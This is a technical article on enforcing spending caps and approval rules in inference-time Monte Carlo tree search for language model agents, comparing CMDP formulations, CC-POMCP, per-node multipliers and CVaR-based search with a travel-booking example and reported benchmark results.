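# Hard constraints in inference-time tree search for language model agents

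## Constrained decisions and tree search

A language model agent is a language model that acts in steps, for example by calling tools or operating a website. Before taking a step, the agent can explore a tree of possible continuations, compare their outcomes and act on the best one. This is called inference-time search because it happens while the model is running, and it does not change the model's weights. Most of these searches optimize only the task score. Real tasks usually have limits too, and a search based only on the score does not enforce them.

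Suppose an agent books work travel for a company. It may spend at most 1,000 dollars on a trip, and it may not buy a non-refundable ticket without the traveller's approval. It can search for flights, read fare conditions, hold a seat, ask the traveller a question, or pay. The spending cap applies to the trip's total, so a 700-dollar flight is fine on its own but breaks the cap if the agent has already paid 400 dollars for a hotel. The ticket rule applies to each step separately, and saving money elsewhere on the trip does not excuse a breach.

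### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The CMDP adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, given everything that has happened so far. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, then state the problem in this form:

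$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_r^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\le d$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ means the average over all runs the policy could produce. The discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ give less weight to later rewards and costs. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below the limit.

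For the travel agent, the state holds the request, the bookings so far and the open web page. The reward might be 1 for an itinerary that gets the traveller to the meeting and 0 otherwise. The spending cap becomes a cost function equal to the dollars spent at each step, with $d = 1{,}000$. The ticket rule needs a separate cost function, which equals 1 for each unapproved non-refundable purchase and 0 for everything else, with $d = 0$. The model can include both. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, and also allows part of the state to be hidden from the agent (a POMDP is a "partially observable" MDP). A travel site is partially observable because the agent sees its pages but not the airline's database.

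A cap on real money needs a discount factor of exactly 1, because a lower factor undercounts later payments. With $\gamma_c = 0.95$, a payment at step 20 counts for only about 36 per cent of its value, so a 1,400-dollar fare bought then would count as roughly 502 dollars and pass under a 1,000-dollar cap. Lee and colleagues define their problem with a factor strictly below 1, as do Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) in *C-MCTS*. The definition in *Threshold UCT* allows a factor of exactly 1.

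### Monte Carlo tree search

Trying every sequence of actions to find a good policy in such a model is impractical, because ten options at each of twelve steps already make a trillion sequences. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulation, exploring promising branches more often. Each node of the tree is a state and each edge is an action. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace the method to two 2006 papers, one by Coulom and one by Kocsis and Szepesvári. They credit it with raising programs for the board game Go from an average amateur level to an advanced one.

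The method repeats four phases until it runs out of time or computation. *Selection* starts at the root, which represents the present situation, and chooses an action at each node until it reaches the edge of the existing tree. *Expansion* adds a new node there, such as the page that follows a click on "hold this seat". *Simulation*, also known as a rollout, continues from the new node to the end of the task using a quick default policy and records the total reward. *Backpropagation* then follows the path back to the root, increasing each node's visit count and updating its average reward. The agent can stop the search at any time and take the root action with the highest average reward so far.

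Much depends on the rule for choosing actions during selection. The usual one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated every node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and machines that have had too few tries to judge. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the rule in the form that work on language models uses. At each node, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest score, where

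$$\mathrm{score}(a)=\bar{q}_a+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{q}_a$ is the estimated future reward of taking action $a$ at this node, $n$ is the number of visits to the node, and $n_a$ is the number of times the search has taken action $a$ from it. The constant $k$ sets how strongly the rule favours actions with few tries.

Suppose the travel agent's search has passed through the root 20 times. In 15 of those passes it held a refundable fare, for an average reward of 0.6. In the other 5 it bought a cheap non-refundable fare without asking, for an average of 0.5. With $k = 1$, the refundable fare scores $0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05$ and the non-refundable one $0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27$, so the next simulation tries the forbidden purchase. The formula has no term for whether a purchase is forbidden. Lee and colleagues write more generally that the rule "does not have any notion of cost constraints",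 and that a planner that uses it unmodified may return a sequence of actions that breaks the limit. Researchers have fixed this by adding cost penalties that adjust during the search, tracking the remaining budget, and pruning branches that they predict will break the limit.

UCT's guarantee covers only reward. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that in an MDP with a fixed number of steps, the probability of picking the wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. On random game trees with $B$ options per move and a depth of $D$ moves, they found that UCT needed on the order of $B^{D/2}$ simulations to settle on the right move, or about 1,000 for two options per move and a depth of 20. Their analysis also shows that the number of times UCT tries each action at a node grows at least logarithmically with the number of visits to that node. The search will therefore keep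 trying the forbidden purchase occasionally for as long as it runs. This is harmless in a board game, where the moves are only simulated, but on a website the search may make a real purchase.

### Tree search with a language model

In a board game, the rules determine the legal moves and the position that follows each one. A language model agent has no such rules, so the model itself does much of this work. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, divides the model's work into three roles: a policy that proposes actions, an evaluator that scores states or actions, and a transition model that predicts the result of an action. For an agent with tools, Li defines a node in the search tree as the task description followed by every action so far, each paired with the tool's response. For an agent operating a website, the node may instead be the state of the site, which the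 agent sees as a page.

Three systems from 2023 established the approach. In Tree of Thoughts, by Yao and colleagues, the model proposes several next steps, a second prompt scores them, and a classical search rather than MCTS keeps the best few or abandons the low scorers. RAP (Reasoning via Planning), by Hao and colleagues, introduced MCTS and used one language model both to propose steps and as a world model that predicts the next state and its reward. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), by Zhou and colleagues, applied MCTS to agents that call tools, so the tree includes responses from an online shop or an encyclopedia. Of the three, LATS is the most similar to the travel agent.

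*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems in which a node is a partial chain of reasoning, a single state and action, or a complete draft that the search keeps revising. The evaluator may be a reward model (a separate network trained to score answers), a program such as a set of unit tests, or the same language model prompted to act as judge. Some reward models score each intermediate step, while others score only finished answers. Selection often adds the language model's probability for an action to the UCT score.

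Systems also differ in how they backpropagate results, and the difference matters for hard limits even where it seems minor for reward. Many pass the average result up the tree. Others pass up the maximum, which the 2026 survey recommends for tasks with a yes-or-no checker, such as writing code. The maximum works when the goal is to find one program that passes the tests. But if chance decides which of ten bookings a branch leads to, and one is good while nine overspend, the maximum rates the branch as highly as its single success.

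Simulation is the phase that has changed most. Playing a booking through to the end with a language model is slow, so an evaluator's score for the new node often replaces the rollout. Planners with neural networks made this change before language models entered the field. *Beyond Games*, a 2023 review of these planners, lists the phases as selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation. The change makes a spending cap harder to check, because a program can add up the bill from a completed rollout, while a score for a half-finished transcript is only a guess about the final bill.

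Researchers who study language model reasoning also tend to assume that nothing outside the model changes unpredictably. According to Wei and colleagues, the "environment" is usually just the growing text, and each step leads to exactly one next state. This is reasonable for a proof but not for an airline's site, where a fare can change between the search and the payment.

A tree search must return to earlier nodes repeatedly, so it matters whether actions can be reversed. Li lists actions as reversible in reasoning and code generation, irreversible in goal-oriented dialogue, and "maybe" reversible in web navigation. The travel agent, for example, can use the back button to leave a results page but not to undo a payment. If the search expands nodes by acting on the live site, UCT will break the ticket rule during planning, before the agent has decided on anything, because it tries every action.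 The search must therefore make payments in a sandbox or predict their results with the transition model.

The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues reports that search improves on greedy decoding (always taking the model's most likely continuation) by 10 to 40 per cent in mathematics and programming, where final answers can be checked reliably. The gains are marginal in open-ended writing, where no such check exists. More search can make results worse when the evaluator's scores correlate only weakly with correctness. For autonomous agents, the survey gives 20 to 50 rollouts as a typical setting. This is far fewer than the thousand or so simulations that UCT needed on a toy tree with two options per move, so the convergence theorem provides little assurance at this scale. An agent's search depends on the quality of the model's proposals and of the evaluator, for cost as much as for reward.

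### Four meanings of a limit

So far "staying within the limit" has meant what the CMDP takes it to mean, an average. A company that sets a cap of 1,000 dollars per trip probably has something else in mind. Write $C$ for the total cost of one run. It is a random quantity, because fares move, travellers give different answers and the model samples its own words. The *expected-cost constraint* of the CMDP, leaving out discounting, is

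$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d.$$

Expected cost is a property of the policy, averaged over all the runs it could produce. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble at even odds. If losing costs 600 dollars, the gamble adds at least 300 dollars to the policy's expected cost, whether the agent goes on to win or lose.

A *chance constraint* limits how often runs may go over:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\delta.$$

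*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this form alongside the expected-cost form. Its example of a cumulative limit is an electric car that must reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. A car that meets this limit only on average will sometimes run out of energy, so it is more natural to limit the probability of running out. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) uses a chance constraint in its tree search and estimates the probability of failure with a neural network. The tree search by Lee and colleagues instead limits average cost, which it estimates from rollouts.

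Chance constraints have a blind spot of their own: a trip that costs 1,001 dollars and one that costs 10,000 count the same. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size of the overrun into account. It is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and the limit reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\right\}\le d.$$

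The best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the most expensive 5 per cent of trips may average up to 1,000 dollars, so some of them may cost more. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula gives the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the result approaches the worst case.

The strictest reading allows *no violation in any run*:

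$$\mathbb{P}(C\le d)=1.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this an "almost surely" cumulative constraint, and *Saute RL* (2022) uses the same term for a limit that holds with probability 1. The survey also gives a per-step version, $\mathbb{P}[c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi]=1$ for every step $t$, where $\xi$ is the limit on $c$ at each step. The ticket rule is this version with $\xi = 0$. A hard constraint in the strict sense is a condition of this kind, which no run may break.

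The same policy can satisfy one of these readings and violate another. Suppose the travel agent buys a non-refundable ticket without approval in one run out of four, which incurs a cost of 1, and the other three runs have a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.25, so the policy exactly meets an expected-cost limit of 0.25. A quarter of the runs violate a per-run limit of 0. The policy satisfies a chance constraint with $d = 0$ only if $\delta$ is at least 0.25. The CVaR is 1 for the worst quarter of runs and 0.5 for the worst half.

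Even a good CMDP planner may deliberately choose a policy that sometimes exceeds the company's cap. Lee and colleagues stress that the best policy under an expected-cost limit is generally random. Suppose an 800-dollar itinerary earns a reward of 0.6, a 1,600-dollar itinerary earns 1.0, and the average cost may be at most 1,000 dollars. Always taking the cheaper one earns 0.6 and leaves 200 dollars of the allowance unused. The best policy takes the expensive one with probability $(1{,}000-800)/(1{,}600-800)=0.25$, which raises the average cost to exactly 1,000 dollars and the average reward to 0.7. This policy is optimal for the CMDP, but it exceeds the company's cap by 600 dollars on, on average, one trip in four.

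With the right choice of cost, a limit on the average can sometimes enforce a chance constraint, which bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, over $T+1$ steps, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. For 20 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the costs are 0.9995 and −0.0005. Without discounting, the requirement keeps the expected number of unsafe steps to at most 0.01. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most 0.01.

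The implication holds in only one direction. A policy that enters an unsafe state in one run out of 200 and stays there for ten steps violates the constraint in just 0.5 per cent of runs, but its expected number of violations is 0.05, five times the allowance. The general version of this method is Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a quantity to bound the probability of a large value. It is useless for money, because it guarantees that at most 1 per cent of trips reach 1,000 dollars only if the average trip costs no more than 10 dollars.

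The average and strict readings coincide when costs are never negative and the expected-cost limit is zero, because every run must then cost zero, apart from runs of probability zero. The ticket rule, with its limit of 0, is therefore a hard constraint when written as a CMDP. The spending cap can take the same form if the state records the money spent and the cost function assigns a cost of 1 when the total passes 1,000. The difficulty is then in estimation, since a sampling-based planner can seldom establish that a probability is zero. Fifty simulated trips without a violation are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of nearly 6 per cent.

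The distinctions also disappear when nothing is random, because a fixed plan then has the same cost in every run, and that cost equals both its average cost and its CVaR. This is true of much of the language model work that treats the world as a growing text, which may be why researchers there have less need to specify which kind of limit they mean.

Confusingly, planning papers often use "hard" for a limit on expected cost. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer et al., 2023) refers to "hard cost constraints" in its abstract and then defines them as budgets on expected discounted cost. Such a limit is hard in the sense that the policy must meet it as a separate condition, whereas the simpler practice subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, but individual runs can still exceed the limit.

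Parthasarathy and colleagues likewise present the CMDP as a model for safety-critical decisions and set its threshold as the average cost allowed per episode. They also counted violations, which gives some idea of the gap in practice. On Rocksample, a benchmark where a simulated rover examines rocks with an unreliable sensor, they ran ordinary MCTS for 100 episodes with the best fixed penalty on cost. Its average cost stayed close to the limit, but it still produced many violations.

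## Penalties on cost that adjust during the search

A fixed penalty on cost has to be set before the search begins. If it is too small, the planner exceeds the cost limit, and if it is too large, the planner gives up reward for no gain in safety. The right size depends on the limit and on the options available, and those options only become known during the search. Lee and colleagues therefore developed CC-POMCP (Cost-Constrained Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning), which adjusts the penalty as the search runs. They believed it was the first algorithm to apply MCTS to constrained decision processes, and most later work in this area builds on it or competes with it.

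### How CC-POMCP sets the penalty

The penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, which is the amount of reward that the search deducts for each unit of cost. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the constraint disappears and leaves an ordinary MDP in which each step earns $r-\lambda c$. A standard result about linear programs connects the two problems. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the highest penalized reward that any policy can earn from the present state. The best reward available within the cost limit $d$ is then

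$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[V(\lambda)+\lambda d\big].$$

Lee and colleagues prove that the expression in brackets is convex in $\lambda$. Any local minimum is therefore the global minimum, and a procedure that keeps stepping downhill with suitable step sizes will reach it. They also prove that the direction of each step depends on the expected cost of the policy that is best at the current $\lambda$. If that cost exceeds $d$, the multiplier $\lambda$ should rise, and if it is below $d$, $\lambda$ should fall.

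Solving the penalized MDP exactly for every $\lambda$ would take far too long in a large problem, so CC-POMCP mixes the two jobs. It runs one simulation, updates $\lambda$, runs another simulation with the new value, and continues until time runs out. Within a simulation, the search takes the action with the highest score at each node, where

$$\mathrm{score}(a)=\bar{q}_a-\lambda\,\bar{c}_a+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}.$$

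This is the UCT rule with one new term, in which $\bar{c}_a$ is the average future cost recorded after action $a$. Backpropagation keeps reward and cost as separate averages, so the search can weigh them afresh whenever $\lambda$ changes. After each simulation, the algorithm looks at the root, finds the action $a$ with the highest $\bar{q}_a-\lambda\bar{c}_a$, and applies the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha_i\,(\bar{c}_a-d).$$

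The step size $\alpha_i$ of the $i$-th update must shrink so that $\lambda$ settles, but slowly enough that $\lambda$ can still reach the right value, however far away it starts. The standard choice is $\alpha_i = 1/i$.

After every update, the algorithm clips $\lambda$ to the range

$$0\le\lambda\le\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\tau(1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards for one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number $\tau$ is slack: some policy must exist whose expected cost is at least $\tau$ below the limit. The submitted version of the paper apparently had $r_{\max}$ alone in the numerator, and a conference reviewer pointed out that this works only if rewards are never negative. Subtracting $r_{\min}$ repairs it, since adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

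The slack condition fails for a strict rule such as the travel agent's ticket rule, which has a limit of 0. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost below that limit. This means no positive $\tau$ exists, and the range for $\lambda$ has no upper end. The penalty in CC-POMCP can also never decrease under such a rule, because $\bar{c}_a-0$ is never negative, and the theory gives no figure for how large the penalty has to become.

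### An example with two actions

Suppose the travel agent makes a single decision. The safe action, holding a refundable fare, has reward 1 and cost 0. The risky action, buying a non-refundable fare without approval, has reward 3 and cost 1. The limit on average cost is 0.25.

The penalized values are $1$ for the safe action and $3-\lambda$ for the risky one, so they tie at $\lambda=2$. Below 2, the risky action always wins, at a cost of 1, and each update raises $\lambda$ by $0.75\,\alpha_i$. Above 2, the safe action always wins, at a cost of 0, and each update lowers $\lambda$ by $0.25\,\alpha_i$. The multiplier moves towards 2 from both sides. (The safe action leaves slack of 0.25 and there is only one step, so the clipping range runs from 0 to $2/0.25=8$.)

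Yet no value of $\lambda$ other than 2 gives a good policy. At 1.9 the agent incurs four times the allowed cost, and at 2.1 it incurs no cost but earns only 1. The best policy takes the risky action with probability $p$, where $p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=0.25$, so $p=0.25$. Its average reward is $0.25\times 3+0.75\times 1=1.5$. The formula for the dual problem gives the same value, $V(2)+2\times 0.25=1+0.5=1.5$.

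CC-POMCP computes this mixture in an extra step when it has to act. It collects the root actions whose penalized values are nearly equal to the best one and chooses probabilities that bring their average cost as close to the limit as possible. The tolerance for "nearly equal" is wide when the search has tried the actions only a few times and narrows as visits increase. If every candidate's cost is above the limit, the calculation returns the mixture that exceeds it least.

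A company that forbids unapproved purchases would have to set the limit to 0 instead, which brings back the problem of a penalty without an upper bound.

### Blocking actions by their estimated cost

A simpler method is to drop the multiplier and block any action whose estimated cost is above the limit. In the example, this rules out the risky action. That loses a third of the achievable reward if the limit applies to the average cost, but it is the correct result if the constraint is a ban.

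Lee and colleagues rejected blocking because the cost estimates come from noisy simulations. Early in a search, an action's estimate rests on a few rollouts in which a crude default policy makes most of the choices, so a good action can appear to exceed the cost limit. Once the search blocks that action, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. The planner may then reject a policy that meets the limit.

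Their experiments compare CC-POMCP with a baseline agent that blocks actions in this way and acts at random when every action is blocked. On a small test problem where the best policy has to randomize, CC-POMCP converged to that policy and the baseline converged to the best deterministic one. The experiments also used Rocksample, a benchmark in which a rover must collect the good rocks and leave a grid by its right-hand edge. Each use of the rover's sensor cost 1, as did each step with a negative reward, and the limit on discounted cost was 1. Across four versions, with between 3,201 and about 7.4 million states, CC-POMCP's average cost stayed between 0.09 and 0.79, while the baseline's was between 12.7 and 16.3. The baseline's early estimates put nearly every action over the limit, so it mostly moved at random.

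The Rocksample experiments also compared CC-POMCP with CALP, a planner that works out its whole policy in advance from an explicit model of the problem. Given ten minutes, CALP matched CC-POMCP on the smallest version. On the next smallest, its policy had an average cost of 1.20, which exceeds the limit, and there are no CALP results for the two largest versions. CC-POMCP searched for a few seconds per move and needed only a simulator.

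The other large test was the video game Pong. The agent's paddle incurred no cost in the middle fifth of the screen, a cost of 1 in the bands next to it and a cost of 2 near the edges. A tight limit on cost therefore pushes the agent to keep the paddle near the middle even when the ball goes elsewhere. The table gives average discounted costs and average scores, with the agent's score first.

| Cost limit | CC-POMCP cost | CC-POMCP score | Blocking cost | Blocking score |
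|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no effect) | 133.0 | 21.0–0.0 | 136.7 | 21.0–0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7–1.4 | 110.9 | 3.9–18.9 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7–2.8 | 130.4 | 0.6–21.0 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2–13.2 | 131.4 | 0.5–21.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2–20.1 | 131.4 | 0.5–21.0 |

At limits of 50 and above, CC-POMCP works as intended, incurring almost exactly the permitted cost and still winning easily. At the tightest limit, it exceeds the limit by 27 per cent and loses badly. A paddle that stays in the middle incurs no cost, so a policy within the limit presumably exists and the search failed to find it. Lee and colleagues describe the algorithm as "generally respecting the cost constraint", which is fair for four of the five rows.

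One conference reviewer called the Pong test contrived and Rocksample surprisingly easy, because learning about one rock tells the rover nothing about the others. The baseline was also weak. It acts at random whenever it has blocked every action, so it will do badly wherever its first estimates are poor. The results are therefore evidence against blocking actions based on raw rollouts, but they do not show how blocking would perform with better cost estimates. Parthasarathy and colleagues, who block actions using a trained cost predictor, also attribute the excessive caution of earlier methods to the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates.

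### The objection about stopping early

In a published review of the paper by Lee and colleagues, a NeurIPS reviewer argued that people model a problem as a constrained one because the agent must not break the limits during execution, as with a search-and-rescue drone that must not run out of battery. Trading cost against reward through a multiplier is equivalent to the constrained problem only if the planner finds the optimal policy. With limited time, MCTS finds an approximate policy, and the reviewer wrote that "there is no guarantee that the constraints are not violated."

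CC-POMCP does have a convergence theorem. Write $C_\lambda$ for the true expected cost of the policy that is best at the current $\lambda$, and $\hat{C}_t$ for the search's estimate of it after $t$ simulations. The theorem assumes that, for some constant $M$,

$$|C_\lambda-\hat{C}_t|\le M\,\frac{\ln t}{t}.$$

It concludes that, with probability 1 as $t$ goes to infinity, either $\hat{C}_t$ is on the same side of the limit as $C_\lambda$, or $C_\lambda$ is within $M\ln t/t$ of the limit. In the first case the update moves $\lambda$ in the right direction, and in the second $\lambda$ is already nearly right. This follows because an estimate that is off by at most some margin can fall on the wrong side of the limit only when the true value is within that margin of the limit.

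This does not answer the reviewer, because the theorem concerns the long-run direction of the update to $\lambda$ and does not bound the cost of the action the agent takes when the search stops. In the two-action example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 with step sizes $1/i$, the cost estimates are perfect, and there is no allowance for near-ties. After seven updates $\lambda$ is 1.94 and the search still recommends the risky action every time. The eighth update takes $\lambda$ past 2 and reverses the recommendation. The number of updates needed depends on the size of the rewards. If the risky action earned 13 instead of 3, the tie would be at $\lambda=12$, and the same schedule would need about five million updates to get there. If the search stopped before then, it would return a policy with four times the permitted cost.

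The starting value of $\lambda$ determines which kind of error results from stopping early. With the original rewards, a search that starts at $\lambda=8$, the top of its range, recommends the safe action throughout and would need about 15 billion updates before recommending any other. For a hard constraint, this cautious error is the better one. CC-POMCP starts $\lambda$ at a random value, so a user does not know which error to expect. Larger or differently scaled steps would shorten the wait in both cases, but someone has to tune them for each problem.

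The theorem's assumptions raise further doubts. Its proof requires the search to discard its tree after each update of $\lambda$ and to run more and more simulations between updates. The algorithm Lee and colleagues list keeps one tree and updates $\lambda$ after every simulation, so its averages mix choices made under many different penalties. The proof also assumes an error rate of $\ln t/t$, which comes from the original analysis of UCT, now disputed. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shah and colleagues found that analysis incorrect in 2020 because it treats dependent samples as independent. Later proofs cover a version of MCTS with a larger exploration bonus, and the error they guarantee shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ at best. At 10,000 simulations, ignoring constants, that rate gives an error of 0.01, compared with 0.0009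 under the assumed rate.

The reviewer conceded too much in one respect, because even the optimal policy keeps only the average cost within the limit, so the drone that must not run out of battery needs a different constraint as well as a better search.

Kurečka and colleagues report a practical side of the same weakness, that existing tree searches for CMDPs either struggle to find policies that meet the constraint or are too cautious. Some designs avoid the dependence on convergence. Jamgochian and colleagues plan over "options", which are sequences of actions such as a routine for reaching a waypoint. They show that if each option can keep to its assigned budget, the whole plan meets its constraints whenever the search stops. Otherwise, the constraints are met only as the search converges. For the travel agent, an option might be a hotel-booking routine that code prevents from spending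 over 300 dollars. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, also aim for safety at any stopping time, by imposing the constraint directly on the search. They criticize searches guided by multipliers for averaging the results of unsafe actions into their estimates.

### A separate multiplier at each node

CC-POMCP updates $\lambda$ from the cost estimate at the root and then uses that one value everywhere in the tree. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, argue that this makes the search shortsighted, because an agent may need to be bold at one step and careful at the next. A two-step problem of the kind they describe, with numbers added, shows why. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and the agent can follow one of three plans:

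- spend nothing, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0
- spend once and stop, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 1
- spend twice, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 2

With a single multiplier, the penalized values of spending nothing, once and twice are $1$, $4-\lambda$ and $10-2\lambda$. Spending once beats spending nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 3, and it beats spending twice only if $\lambda$ is above 6. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the search concentrates either on spending nothing, which is too cautious, or on spending twice, which breaks the limit.

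This is a fault if the limit applies to every run, but not if it applies to the average. Under an average limit of 1, tossing a coin between spending nothing and spending twice earns 5.5 on average, which beats the 4 from spending once, and its average cost is 1. If no run may cost more than 1, the coin toss is ruled out because half its runs cost 2. Spending once is then the best plan, and a single multiplier cannot select it.

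Recursive dual ascent, the remedy that Stocco and colleagues propose, gives every node $h$ its own multiplier. A new node copies its parent's value. Each time a simulation passes through the node and takes action $a$, the search applies

$$\lambda(h)\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda(h)+\alpha\,(\bar{c}_{h,a}-d_h)\big\},$$

where $\bar{c}_{h,a}$ is the estimated cost from that node onwards and $d_h$ is an estimate of the remaining budget there. In the three-plan problem, the remaining budget after spending once is 0. The multiplier at that node keeps rising while the search prefers to spend again, and once it passes 6 the search prefers to stop. The first purchase then leads to a total cost of 1, so the root can keep a multiplier below 3 and choose it.

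Stocco and colleagues compared the two designs on three problems. They averaged the costs and also counted the runs that ended over budget, which makes their results unusually informative about hard limits.

| Problem | Cost limit | Average cost, one multiplier | Average cost, one per node | Runs over budget, one multiplier | Runs over budget, one per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 59% | 27% |
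| LightDark | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 10% | 2% |
| Spillpoint | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 80% | 90% |

In Tiger, the agent must open one of two doors. A tiger is behind one of them, and the agent can listen for it before choosing. With one multiplier, the penalty settled at a low value and the agent tended to open a door immediately. The average cost was well within the limit, but 59 of the 100 runs exceeded it. With separate multipliers, the agent listened first and violations fell by more than half, but the average reward dropped from −4.8 to −16.2.

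The trade-off between safety and reward was better in LightDark, where an agent unsure of its position must locate itself before heading for a goal, and must avoid a region of high cost. The best opening move was the largest safe step. The search with separate multipliers chose it in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent for the other design. The share of runs over budget dropped from 10 to 2 per cent, while reward fell from 30.3 to 28.0, well within the margin of error.

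Spillpoint, which simulates storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks, is the only one of the three with a limit of 0, and both designs exceeded it in eight or nine of their ten runs. Stocco and colleagues remark that a single large multiplier is enough when no violation is allowable. The two designs did match on reward and average cost, but neither enforced the limit. The leaks were tiny on average, and a penalty proportional to cost is tiny when the cost is tiny. Forbidding any leak requires either a cost that is large for even the smallest leak or a check that does not trade cost against reward.

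Like CC-POMCP, the method has no guarantee if the search stops early, as Stocco and colleagues acknowledge. It can also converge more slowly than CC-POMCP because it must adjust each multiplier separately. With the 20 to 50 rollouts typical of language model agents, most nodes below the root would receive only a few visits, and their multipliers would stay close to the values copied from their parents.

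### Penalizing the worst runs

The Tiger results show how a penalty on average cost can leave most runs over budget. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, apply the penalty to the worst runs instead. Their CVaR-MCTS replaces the average cost of an action with an estimate of its conditional value at risk, taken from the most expensive fraction $\alpha$ of simulated runs. (They write $\alpha$ for the remaining fraction, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.) At each node $s$ the search takes the action with the highest

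$$\bar{q}_a+\beta_R\,u_a-\lambda_s\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a+\beta_C\,u_a-B_s\right),\qquad u_a=\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{1+n_a}}.$$

Here $B_s$ is the remaining budget, $u_a$ is large for actions that have been tried only a few times, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are constants. Each node has its own multiplier $\lambda_s$, which rises whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds $B_s$.

The term $u_a$ appears twice with opposite signs, making a rarely tried action more attractive for its possible reward and less attractive for its possible cost. When $\lambda_s\beta_C$ is greater than $\beta_R$, the second effect is larger and the search tends to avoid untried actions. This is prudent when an action may be catastrophic, but it also keeps the search from discovering that an unfamiliar action is safe.

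Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) type, meaning that a statement holds to within a margin $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $K$ separate costs, each between 0 and 1 per step, and with $\beta_C=\sqrt{2}$, it reads as follows. If the estimated CVaR is at or below the limit, then the true CVaR is at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the search has visited each internal node at least

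$$N=\frac{4}{\alpha^{2}}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

times. The guarantee starts from an estimate that already meets the limit, so it does not promise that the search will find such a policy.

For a bound on one cost over the worst 10 per cent of runs, with a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, $N$ is about 148,000 visits at every internal node. With 50 visits, the margin would be about 5.4. The proof measures cost on a scale that ends at 1, so the bound would not rule out any cost.

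The proof is also narrower than the theorem. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent samples, to simulated runs. These runs are not independent, because a tree search changes its choices in response to earlier runs. Shah and colleagues found much the same fault in the analysis of UCT. The proof uses the average cost per step, while the theorem is about the total cost. The proof also sets the number of sampled runs equal to the number of steps in a run, so its last line gives a minimum run length instead of the theorem's minimum number of visits.

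Santos and colleagues point out that only the entropic family of risk measures, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, can be broken down step by step as dynamic programming requires. Keeping CVaR within a budget at each node therefore does not generally guarantee the intended tail limit at the root. CVaR-MCTS is also unclear about what the node's budget is. Its stated update subtracts the estimated CVaR from $B_s$, but one of the later proofs treats $B_s$ as depending only on costs already incurred.

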